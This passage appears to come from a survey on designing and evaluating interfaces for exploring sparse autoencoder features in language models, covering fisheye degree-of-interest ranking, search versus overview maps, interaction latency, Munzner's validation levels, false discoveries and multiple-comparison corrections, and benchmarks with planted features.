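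A single map of all 50 million features also has no natural set of coordinates. A direction has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small and 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B, so the cosine similarity between the two is undefined. A map that covers both models has to position features by something they share, such as the wording of explanations or activations on the same texts.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* used feature explanations to compare separately trained autoencoders and found that autoencoders for nearby layers of the residual stream were highly similar. A map of every layer would therefore contain many near-repeats, and someone who looked at only one layer might miss less than they would expect from the total number of features. However, two features with the same description could have different effects on the output.

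A crowded area on the wine map means people wrote many similar reviews, but on a feature map it could simply reflect feature splitting. The size of a cluster is therefore a poor guide to how much the model uses a concept. Projection can add further distortion, as the maps in Concept Explorer and SAE Semantic Explorer show.

### Search first

Someone investigating a single item may not need a map. Van Ham and Perer argued this about large networks in *Search, Show Context, Expand on Demand* (2009). For example, a fraud analyst wants to know how one suspicious account connects to others, and a programmer wants to know what depends on one piece of code. Drawings of a whole network are often too cluttered for either task, and grouping the items can produce clusters with no clear meaning.

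In van Ham and Perer's alternative, the user searches for an item and picks one result as the focus. The system shows a small set of related items around it, and the user expands the picture in a promising direction. They tried this on more than 300,000 US federal court cases linked by 3.3 million citations. In one example, a user searches for "religion AND discrimination" and selects a 1980 case about a state board of barber examiners. The display includes *McDonnell Douglas v. Green*, an important Supreme Court ruling on employment discrimination, even though it didn't match the search terms and had no direct citation link to the 1980 case. Drawing every case within two links would have put 2,345 cases on the screen.

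Context can also expose a bad match. A search for "evolution" returned a case seven links away from the main group of cases about evolution and creationism. The case turned out to concern the "evolution of common law". A feature browser could help in the same way. If a feature's explanation mentions evolution but all its neighbors concern legal doctrine, the user has reason to doubt that the feature relates to biology.

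Van Ham and Perer call their evidence anecdotal, and neither of them was a legal expert. Features also don't cite each other, so a designer has to decide what counts as a link. A link could mean that two features have similar directions, are active on the same tokens, or influence each other in an attribution graph. Attribution links are closest to the court example because each one stands for a specific relationship rather than a general resemblance, but an attribution graph covers only one prompt.

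### Degree of interest

Once the user has chosen a focus, the system has to decide what else to show. Van Ham and Perer adapted a formula that Furnas, in *Generalized Fisheye Views*, had introduced in 1986. Furnas compared it to a famous poster of a New Yorker's view of the country, which shows Manhattan street by street and reduces everything west of New Jersey to a few landmarks. If *y* is the focus, the degree of interest (DOI) of another item *x* is

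$$\text{DOI}(x\mid y)=\text{API}(x)-D(x,y)$$

API stands for "a priori importance", the item's importance regardless of the focus, and *D* is the item's distance from the focus. In a tree, items nearer the top are more important, so Furnas set API to minus the number of levels the item is below the top. *D* is the number of links between the item and the focus.

Suppose a browser arranges features in a small tree, and the user is looking at a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge:

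| Item | Parent | Importance | Distance from the focus | Degree of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | none | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Places | All features | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| California | Places | −2 | 1 | −3 |
| Golden Gate Bridge (focus) | California | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Berkeley | California | −3 | 2 | −5 |
| Africa | Places | −2 | 3 | −5 |
| Code | All features | −1 | 4 | −5 |
| Zambia | Africa | −3 | 4 | −7 |
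| Python | Code | −2 | 5 | −7 |
| "For" loops | Python | −3 | 6 | −9 |

At a threshold of −3, the browser shows only the path from the top of the tree to the bridge. Lowering the threshold to −5 adds Berkeley, Africa and Code. The user then sees a neighboring feature in detail and distant subjects only as headings.

The savings are much larger in a big tree. If every heading has ten branches, eight levels are enough for 50 million features. A threshold that adds the siblings of every item on the path would show only 81 items, the top heading plus ten items at each of the eight levels below it.

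Furnas tested the idea with 20 people and an unfamiliar classification of plants. The participants saw two excerpts from a long list and had to say which came first. They were right 52% of the time with two ordinary excerpts, 64% with one ordinary excerpt and one fisheye view, and 75% with two fisheye views. Guessing would give 50%, so the ordinary excerpts were almost useless for this task. Furnas attributed the result to the fisheye views showing the structural information people needed, so it is weak evidence about tasks where the structure itself is doubtful.

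A tree of features would be doubtful in just this way. A feature for "plant" might belong under both gardening and manufacturing, and a tree gives it only one parent. Van Ham and Perer's version works on networks, where an item can have many neighbors. It also adds a term for how well the item matches the user's search *z*. With distance again written as a subtraction, the formula is

$$\text{DOI}(x\mid y,z)=\text{API}(x)+\text{UI}(x,z)-D(x,y)$$

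UI stands for "user interest". Suppose someone searches for "fox" and selects the Fox News feature as the focus. A feature for wolves has an importance of 0.8, a search match of 0.3 and a distance of 0.2, so it scores 0.8 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.9. A feature for foxes in children's stories scores 0.4 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.6, so the wolf feature ranks higher. If the user doubles the weight of the search match, the scores become 1.2 and 1.5, and the story feature moves ahead. Neither ranking is the correct one, so van Ham and Perer gave users sliders for the weights.

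The system repeatedly adds the highest-scoring neighbor of the items already shown until the display reaches a size limit. An interesting item could stay hidden behind a dull one, so the system first lets each item inherit a fraction of its most important neighbor's value. It never has to draw or lay out the whole network. Heer and Card (2003), in *Efficient User Interest Estimation in Fisheye Views*, had already computed such scores fast enough for fluid interaction with more than 100,000 items, several times the 16,384 features in one of ConceptViz's autoencoders.

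Defining importance is the difficult part. In the court network, a case's importance depended partly on its citation count, so some routine procedural rulings with thousands of citations kept appearing. Van Ham and Perer therefore capped the effect of citations. Ranking features by activation density would cause the same problem by favoring very common ones. Explanation scores are too noisy for this purpose. Predicted stability across training runs is a better candidate, although a stable feature can still be irrelevant to the user's question.

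### Suggesting where to look next

Degree of interest can also guide users toward items that are not yet on the screen. Van Ham and Perer highlight the most promising directions for expansion, usually fewer than five, so that users don't have to open dozens of items at random. *Multi-Entity Graph Guidance* (von Landesberger et al., 2017) applies the idea to journalists exploring a network of people, organizations or other entities. The system uses the journalist's preferences to suggest relevant parts of the network.

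Guidance based on preferences could reinforce a user's mistaken interpretation of a feature. Someone who believes that a feature represents botany would receive more features and passages about botany, which would strengthen the belief without properly testing it. A better system would also recommend possible counterexamples, such as the points far from the diagonal in ConceptViz's matrix. Li and colleagues leave users to notice these points themselves, but marking the three most suspicious ones would be a small change.

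### When a map beats a search box

Users can browse an overview of the features, which is limited by its measure of similarity, or search them, which requires a good question. The better choice depends on what they want to know.

Search usually works better than a map when the user has a concept, a prompt or a mistake to investigate. Searching explanations also relies on a measure of similarity, but false matches are easier to catch. The user can read the results and reject irrelevant ones, whereas a misplaced dot on a map looks like any other dot. Neither method shows the user which relevant features it missed.

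An overview is more useful than search when the question is about the collection as a whole. Pirolli, Schank and colleagues (1996) studied an early overview system in *Scatter/Gather Browsing Communicates the Topic Structure of a Very Large Text Collection*. The system groups similar documents, summarizes each group, and lets users move through the summaries at different levels of detail. It is meant to show people which topics a collection contains, which they can't learn by searching for a topic they already know.

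The map also has to be based on the kind of similarity the researcher is asking about. Concept Explorer's map of explanations revealed a group of faulty explanations because the fault was in their wording, but it would be a poor way to find features with nearly identical directions. Comparing the directions themselves within one layer would work better for that, and may not require a picture.

Random sampling is a third option that needs neither a similarity measure nor a question. Neuronpedia has a button that opens a random feature. A researcher who viewed 400 random features from one collection for 30 seconds each would finish in less than three and a half hours. If they classified the features correctly, they could estimate what share of the collection concerns program code, for instance, to within about five percentage points. But sampling is almost useless for finding rare concepts.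 If one feature in 10,000 concerns volcanoes, the chance of seeing one in the sample is about 4%.

### How much half a second matters

Liu and Heer tested whether small delays affect how people explore large datasets. Sixteen participants with experience in data analysis used imMens to explore 4.5 million location check-ins and 140 million flights, for up to 30 minutes each, and described what they noticed as they worked. In one of the two sessions, each operation that queried the data took an extra half second.

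The delay made people less active. They covered less of the data and made fewer observations, generalizations and hypotheses per minute. The delay affected brushing most, which means moving the pointer over a bar to highlight the matching data in other charts. Brushing normally took 20 milliseconds, so the delay made it 26 times slower. Zooming already took a second, and people did not zoom significantly less often when it took a second and a half.

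Most participants were unaware of the effect. Six didn't report any difference in speed, and 15 of the 16 thought the delay had not influenced them, so asking users whether a tool is fast enough is not a reliable test. People who had the delay in their first session also made observations at a lower rate in the second, when the delay was gone. But Liu and Heer counted what people said without checking whether it was true, so the study doesn't show that a faster tool leads to more correct conclusions.

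In a feature browser, the fast operations are often not the important ones. Filters and top-activating examples can appear almost at once because the data already exist. Testing a new sentence or steering the model takes longer because a large model has to run. In one experiment, people who faced delays in some operations tended to spend more time adjusting color sliders, which still responded immediately. Users of a feature browser might similarly read more top examples instead of waiting for a test that could show their interpretation of a feature is wrong.

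Designers could reduce this temptation by running likely tests in advance. For example, when a user opens the "plant" feature, the browser could start testing sentences about factories and ferns before the user asks. imMens similarly loads data for views the user may open next. Van Ham and Perer's searches took about 15 seconds, which may be acceptable once at the start of an investigation but not every time the pointer moves.

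### From 50 million features to five

The table shows one way a researcher could combine the principles to find features in Gemma 2 2B that represent factories. The starting number and the first result come from real collections, and the rest are illustrative.

| Step | Principle | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| Start with everything on Neuronpedia | none | 50,000,000 |
| Choose the model and one autoencoder per layer | Faceted filtering | 425,984 |
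| Chart activation density by layer and set aside very common features | Aggregation, then filtering | 400,000 |
| Search the explanations and run example sentences | Search | 200 |
| Pick a good match and rank the others around it | Degree of interest | 40 |
| Read the feature pages | Details on demand | 12 |
| Add neighbors that the system suggests | Guidance | 15 |
| Test predictions on new text and by steering | Hypothesis testing | 5 |

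The first two filters remove more than 99% of the features without using explanations. The researcher should keep the very common features in a separate list, since a broad feature for industry could be among them.

The search then uses two methods because they fail in different ways. One looks for explanations similar to "factories and manufacturing sites". The other runs the model on sentences such as "The plant closed and 300 workers lost their jobs" and keeps the features that are active on "plant" in those sentences but not in "She watered the plant". The second method can find a factory feature even if its explanation is bad.

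After ranking the results, the researcher reads 40 feature pages, including the weak activations on each. At three minutes per page, this takes two hours. Some features probably respond to any mention of work, and others only to the word "factory". The browser then suggests three more features that are active on the same sentences but have unrelated explanations.

Huang and colleagues recommend repeated hypothesis testing for such interfaces. For each of the 15 remaining features, the researcher writes down a prediction before running a test. A real factory feature should be active on "The bottling works hired a night shift", which contains neither "factory" nor "plant", and inactive on "A factory reset erased my phone". Steering can then show whether the feature also makes the model write about factories, although an early-layer feature can fail this test and still be a real factory feature.

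If the tests take 20 minutes per feature, the investigation fits into about one working day. The test sentences must be different from those used in the search. Even then, one or two of the 15 candidates might pass by luck. The researcher should save the searches, predictions and rejected features, following Shneiderman's advice about history. Neuronpedia's shareable lists can hold the five features that passed, but a list of only these would not show how many candidates failed.

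The model may have better features than these five. To estimate what the search missed, the researcher could test a random sample of the features that were active on the factory sentences but ranked below the first 200. If several also pass, the search was too narrow, and the researcher can use them as new starting points.

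## Testing whether a visualization tool leads to correct conclusions

A researcher could finish the factory search described above with five features that passed every test and still misunderstand some of them. To show that a tool reduces such mistakes, its designers have to give people questions with known answers and count the wrong conclusions. Designers of feature browsers have rarely done this. The PatchLens quiz and the questions in the ELIA study had right answers, but neither measured whether users could work out what an unfamiliar feature does.

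### Munzner's four levels

Tamara Munzner's *A Nested Model for Visualization Design and Validation* (2009) divides visualization design into four levels. Each level builds on the one above it, so a mistake at an upper level undermines the levels below it. The examples in the table apply these levels to feature browsers.

| Level | How it can fail | Example in a feature browser | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|---|
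| Problem | Users don't have this problem | An overview of all features for people who only want to debug one answer | Interview and observe users |
| Abstraction | The tool shows the wrong data | A map of explanations for someone looking for similar directions | Let users work on their own questions |
| Display and interaction | Users can't read the data correctly | A UMAP picture whose gaps look like real separations | Measure time and errors in a laboratory |
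| Algorithm | The program is too slow or incorrect | A steering test so slow that people skip it | Analyze and time the program |

Munzner's example of a wrong abstraction comes from the early web, when designers drew the links between pages to help people who felt lost. Nobody needs to understand that network to find a page, so even an excellent drawing only gave people more to think about.

Weak papers often test something other than what they claim. For example, the speed at which Embedding Atlas draws its maps isn't evidence that people interpret them correctly. A laboratory study with assigned tasks can't show that anyone does those tasks outside the lab. Poor results can also mislead, since users may reject a well-chosen map only because its labels load slowly.

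### Ratings, interviews and field studies

The most common evidence for the systems described so far is the usage scenario, in which the designers work through an example. Usage scenarios show that a tool can lead to a finding when someone who knows it well chooses the example. Expert interviews are better at uncovering problems. For example, one expert interviewed about AttentionViz worried about the shapes that UMAP produces.

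Timed tasks can measure errors as well as speed. Munzner cites an experiment on displays of trends in which people analyzed static pictures faster than animation, and were also more accurate with a set of small charts. A controlled comparison like this can separate the effect of the display from the users' skill, but only for the tasks the researchers chose.

Satisfaction ratings are weak evidence because people who don't know the right answer can't tell when a tool has misled them. The students who rated ConceptViz highly might have given the same ratings if they had picked the wrong features. People can also trust a tool for reasons unrelated to its output. In the workshop that Lincroft and colleagues held before designing PatchLens, some philosophy students said they trusted the logit lens because of their contact with the organizers. Munzner recommends informal usability studies for improving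 a design but doesn't count them as validation.

A feature page can satisfy a user and still be wrong. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests whether features activate on newly generated text that resembles their activating examples. Eight features had explanation scores above 0.9 but a sensitivity of 0. For three of them, the test may be at fault, because the generated passages began with the words that should have activated the feature. The other five are clearer evidence that an explanation that fits the examples well may not predict whether the feature activates on new text.

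Long-term field studies show whether a tool helps people with their own work. Munzner considered them far too rare in 2009, and they are still hard to find for interpretability tools. Adoption is easier to measure, but people often fail to adopt good tools and sometimes adopt poor ones.

There is also little published research on how interpretability researchers work. Northeastern University's *Participant Information Sheet for Exempt Research* (2025) describes a project that interviews researchers for 15 to 30 minutes about how they use interpretability methods and what difficulties they encounter. The project doesn't appear to have published results yet. Davis's *Visualizing Interpretability* (2025) reports a survey and one interview, but the survey's only published chart shows two responses. The interviewee feared that researchers might be reluctant to try new tools, which would be another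 reason not to judge a tool by its adoption.

Northeastern University (2026) offered a course that put doctoral students from other fields in teams with computer scientists to study how language models encode concepts from those fields. Researchers could run a field study by following such teams for a semester and checking which of their early conclusions held up in later experiments.

### False discoveries in visual exploration

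Someone who looks at enough random data will eventually see a pattern. *Towards Accessible Data Analysis* (Zgraggen, 2018) gives the example of a charity that compares ten years of donor records to see whether its thank-you gifts affect repeat donations. The data are random, but 2016 stands out, and a test of that year alone gives a *p*-value of 0.028. (A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect.) Correcting for all ten comparisons raises the *p*-value to 0.306.

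Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, measured how often people using a visualization tool reach false conclusions. They gave 28 university students artificial data about either shoppers or sleep, with 300 or 1,000 records. The sleep data had ten attributes, such as stress and hours of sleep, and the shopping data had 12. The researchers knew which findings were true because they had randomly paired the attributes and made each pair correlated, leaving all other combinations unrelated.

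The students explored the data for up to 15 minutes with bar charts, heatmaps and filters, and wrote down any observations they considered reliable. They recorded 155 usable observations. On average, 37.5% of a student's observations were correct. Students were wrong 73.8% of the time when they said that a pattern existed, but almost never when they said that there was none.

These numbers partly reflect how few real relationships the data contained. With ten attributes, five of the 45 possible pairs were related, and with 12 attributes, six of the 66 were. Someone who picked pairs at random and claimed they were related would be wrong about 90% of the time. The students therefore probably did better than chance, though the comparison is rough because they also made claims about averages and the shapes of distributions. They couldn't use knowledge of the subject to reject implausible patterns.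 But real relationships may be even rarer in a feature collection, where perhaps 20 features out of thousands relate to a given concept.

Zgraggen and colleagues then converted the observations into statistical tests. According to lecture slides by Garg and Wang (2022), *Human-in-the-loop Data Analytics*, 11% of the findings that passed were false when the tests reused the original data, although the researchers had aimed for 5%. The share was 4.6% with new data, and 6% with the original data after correcting for every comparison the students had made.

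Counting those comparisons took a lot of work. The researchers and each student watched the recording of that student's session together, using eye-tracking data to identify patterns the student had looked for but not reported. They found about 22 unreported comparisons per person, four times the number of written observations. A feature browser could record every page and search automatically, which would at least show how many features a user had considered.

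Koonchanok et al. (2023) warn that systems designed for rapid exploration can lead people to see insights in noise. In Liu and Heer's study, people made more observations without the delay, and some of the extra ones may have been false insights of this kind.

Better displays of uncertainty can reduce false discoveries. In *Odds and Insights*, Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) gave online participants a task with several comparisons and payments that rewarded caution. With some displays, participants made fewer false discoveries than they would have by not correcting for multiple comparisons, but they still did worse than a standard statistical procedure. Pu and Kay (2018), in *The Garden of Forking Paths in Visualization*, argue that reviewers should consider the risk of false discoveries when they evaluate new visual analytics tools.

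### How many false finds to expect

Suppose a researcher tests 2,000 features for a connection with medical advice, and 20 really have one. The test detects 80% of the real connections and wrongly passes 5% of the other features. The researcher can expect 0.8 × 20 = 16 real finds and 0.05 × 1,980 = 99 false ones. In general, if *r* of *m* features are real, the test detects a share *d* of them, and it wrongly passes a share *α* of the rest, then

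$$\text{share of finds that are false}\approx\frac{\alpha(m-r)}{\alpha(m-r)+d\,r}$$

The share of false finds is 99/115, or 86%, even though the test has an error rate of 5%. If the researcher repeats the test on new text with the same error rates, about 13 real features and five false ones will pass both times, and the share of false finds will fall to 28%. But this assumes the errors in the two tests are independent. If every sentence about medical advice contains the word "doctor", a feature for that word could pass both tests.

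Statistical corrections are stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 2,000 features each one needs a *p*-value below 0.000025. This keeps the chance of even one false find to 5% at most, but it can miss many real features. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false finds. It sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which

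$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,\alpha$$

and accepts the first *k* results. For five features with *p*-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.027, 0.2 and 0.6, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three pass. Now suppose the user had also looked at 45 other features and dismissed them, all with *p*-values above 0.2. The first three thresholds shrink to 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, and nothing passes. Leaving the dismissed features out of the count would make the evidence look much better than it is.

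### Tests with a known answer

For real language models, nobody has a complete list of the true features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) therefore generates artificial activations from 16,384 known features. Each feature is a fixed direction in a 768-dimensional space, and an average of 34 are active at once. Many are arranged in hierarchies, where a "dog" feature could be active only when its parent, "animal", is active. Sibling features, such as "dog" and "bird", cannot be active together.

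Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with 4,096 features on these activations, then matched each learned feature with the planted feature whose direction was most similar. They scored each learned feature by how well its activity predicted its match's activity. Matryoshka autoencoders did best, with an F1 of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct answers reached 0.974, so the information was available in the activations. Another type of autoencoder reconstructed the activations best but recovered the planted features poorly.

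The results still depend on the details of the test. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used the same artificial data and found that Matryoshka autoencoders recovered the planted features worst of four types. Its training settings and measure of recovery differed, which may explain the disagreement. Its results also show that good reconstruction is not enough, since one autoencoder explained 84% of the variance while the average similarity between its features and the planted ones was only 0.375.

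SynthSAEBench, which Lin and colleagues announced as an addition to the SAELens software library in April 2026, has no text, and so no top-activating examples for people to read. It therefore tests autoencoders rather than feature pages, but it could also test a map of features. The planted directions are random and unrelated to the family trees, so any clusters on a map of those directions would be artifacts of the projection. A map based on which features are active together should show the trees.

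It also helps to include examples that should clearly fail or succeed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests evaluation scores with 35 trained autoencoders, three deliberately damaged ones and a "perfect oracle" that uses the true features. A good score should rank the oracle first and the damaged autoencoders last. For a feature browser, the damaged examples could be pages of randomly chosen passages, like the random sentence sets Bolukbasi and colleagues used. Users who confidently explain such a page are seeing patterns that aren't there.

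### Predictions and interventions

Researchers can test a user's understanding of a real feature without knowing what the feature truly means. They show the user 20 new sentences, ten of which activate the feature, and ask which ones do. A user who guesses at random has about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 right. The inactive sentences should include near misses, such as sentences about Los Angeles for a feature that responds only to Berkeley.

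Interventions test whether a feature affects the output. *From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight machine-learning practitioners as they investigated known faults in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In one task, words written on a picture made the model misclassify it. In the other, replacing a man with a woman in a picture shifted the model's predictions toward lower-status jobs. Participants first saw which learned features had contributed to the prediction, and could then strengthen or suppress them.

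All eight participants corrected both faults. Before they could intervene, those who strongly trusted the explanations did so because the explanations seemed plausible. Afterward, six based their trust on how the model responded. This is a better reason for trust, but a successful correction doesn't require understanding. One participant fixed the first fault on the fourth attempt without identifying the fault or the feature responsible for it. Only one participant correctly understood what the control did to a feature's activation.

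Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that both faults were easy to see in the pictures and that the perfect success rate makes it impossible to compare tools. Participants always got the controls second, when they already knew the task. A harder version would vary the order and ask users to predict each intervention's effect, including on other pictures, before running it.

### A map, a search box and a ranked list

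The same methods could show which way of finding features works best. Researchers would add 120 planted features to about 16,000 real ones from a single layer. Each planted feature would follow a written rule, such as "active on 'plant' when it means a factory". The researchers would label a text collection by these rules and generate ordinary feature pages from the labels. They would then give a third of the planted features a plausible but wrong explanation.

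Every participant would use three interfaces, each with different planted features as targets:

- a map that places features by their explanations
- a search box that compares a query with the explanations
- a list that ranks features by how much more active they are on one set of sentences than on another

The search box and the map would have the same feature pages, time limits and response times. In one task, participants would look for a named concept, which should suit the search box. In another, they would look for an unexpected subject with many features, such as beekeeping, without being told what the subject is, which should suit the map.

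For each feature they report, participants would describe when it is active, state their confidence, and predict its activity on 20 new sentences. The prediction test also works for any real features they report, because the researchers can run the model on the same sentences. The researchers need the planted features to count what participants missed. The software would record every feature that participants opened, including those they dismissed.

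A study with 48 participants could assign eight to each of the six possible orders of the three interfaces. If the average difference between two interfaces is half the standard deviation of that difference across participants, the study would have a better than 80% chance of detecting it, even after a Bonferroni correction for three comparisons.

The wrong explanations would help show why people did poorly with the map. If they missed mainly the features with wrong explanations, the problem would be in the data behind the map, at Munzner's abstraction level. If they also missed many features with correct explanations, the display would be a more likely cause. Planted features follow cleaner rules than real ones, so the study would probably underestimate how often people misinterpret real features. Its comparison of the three interfaces should be more reliable than its error rates.
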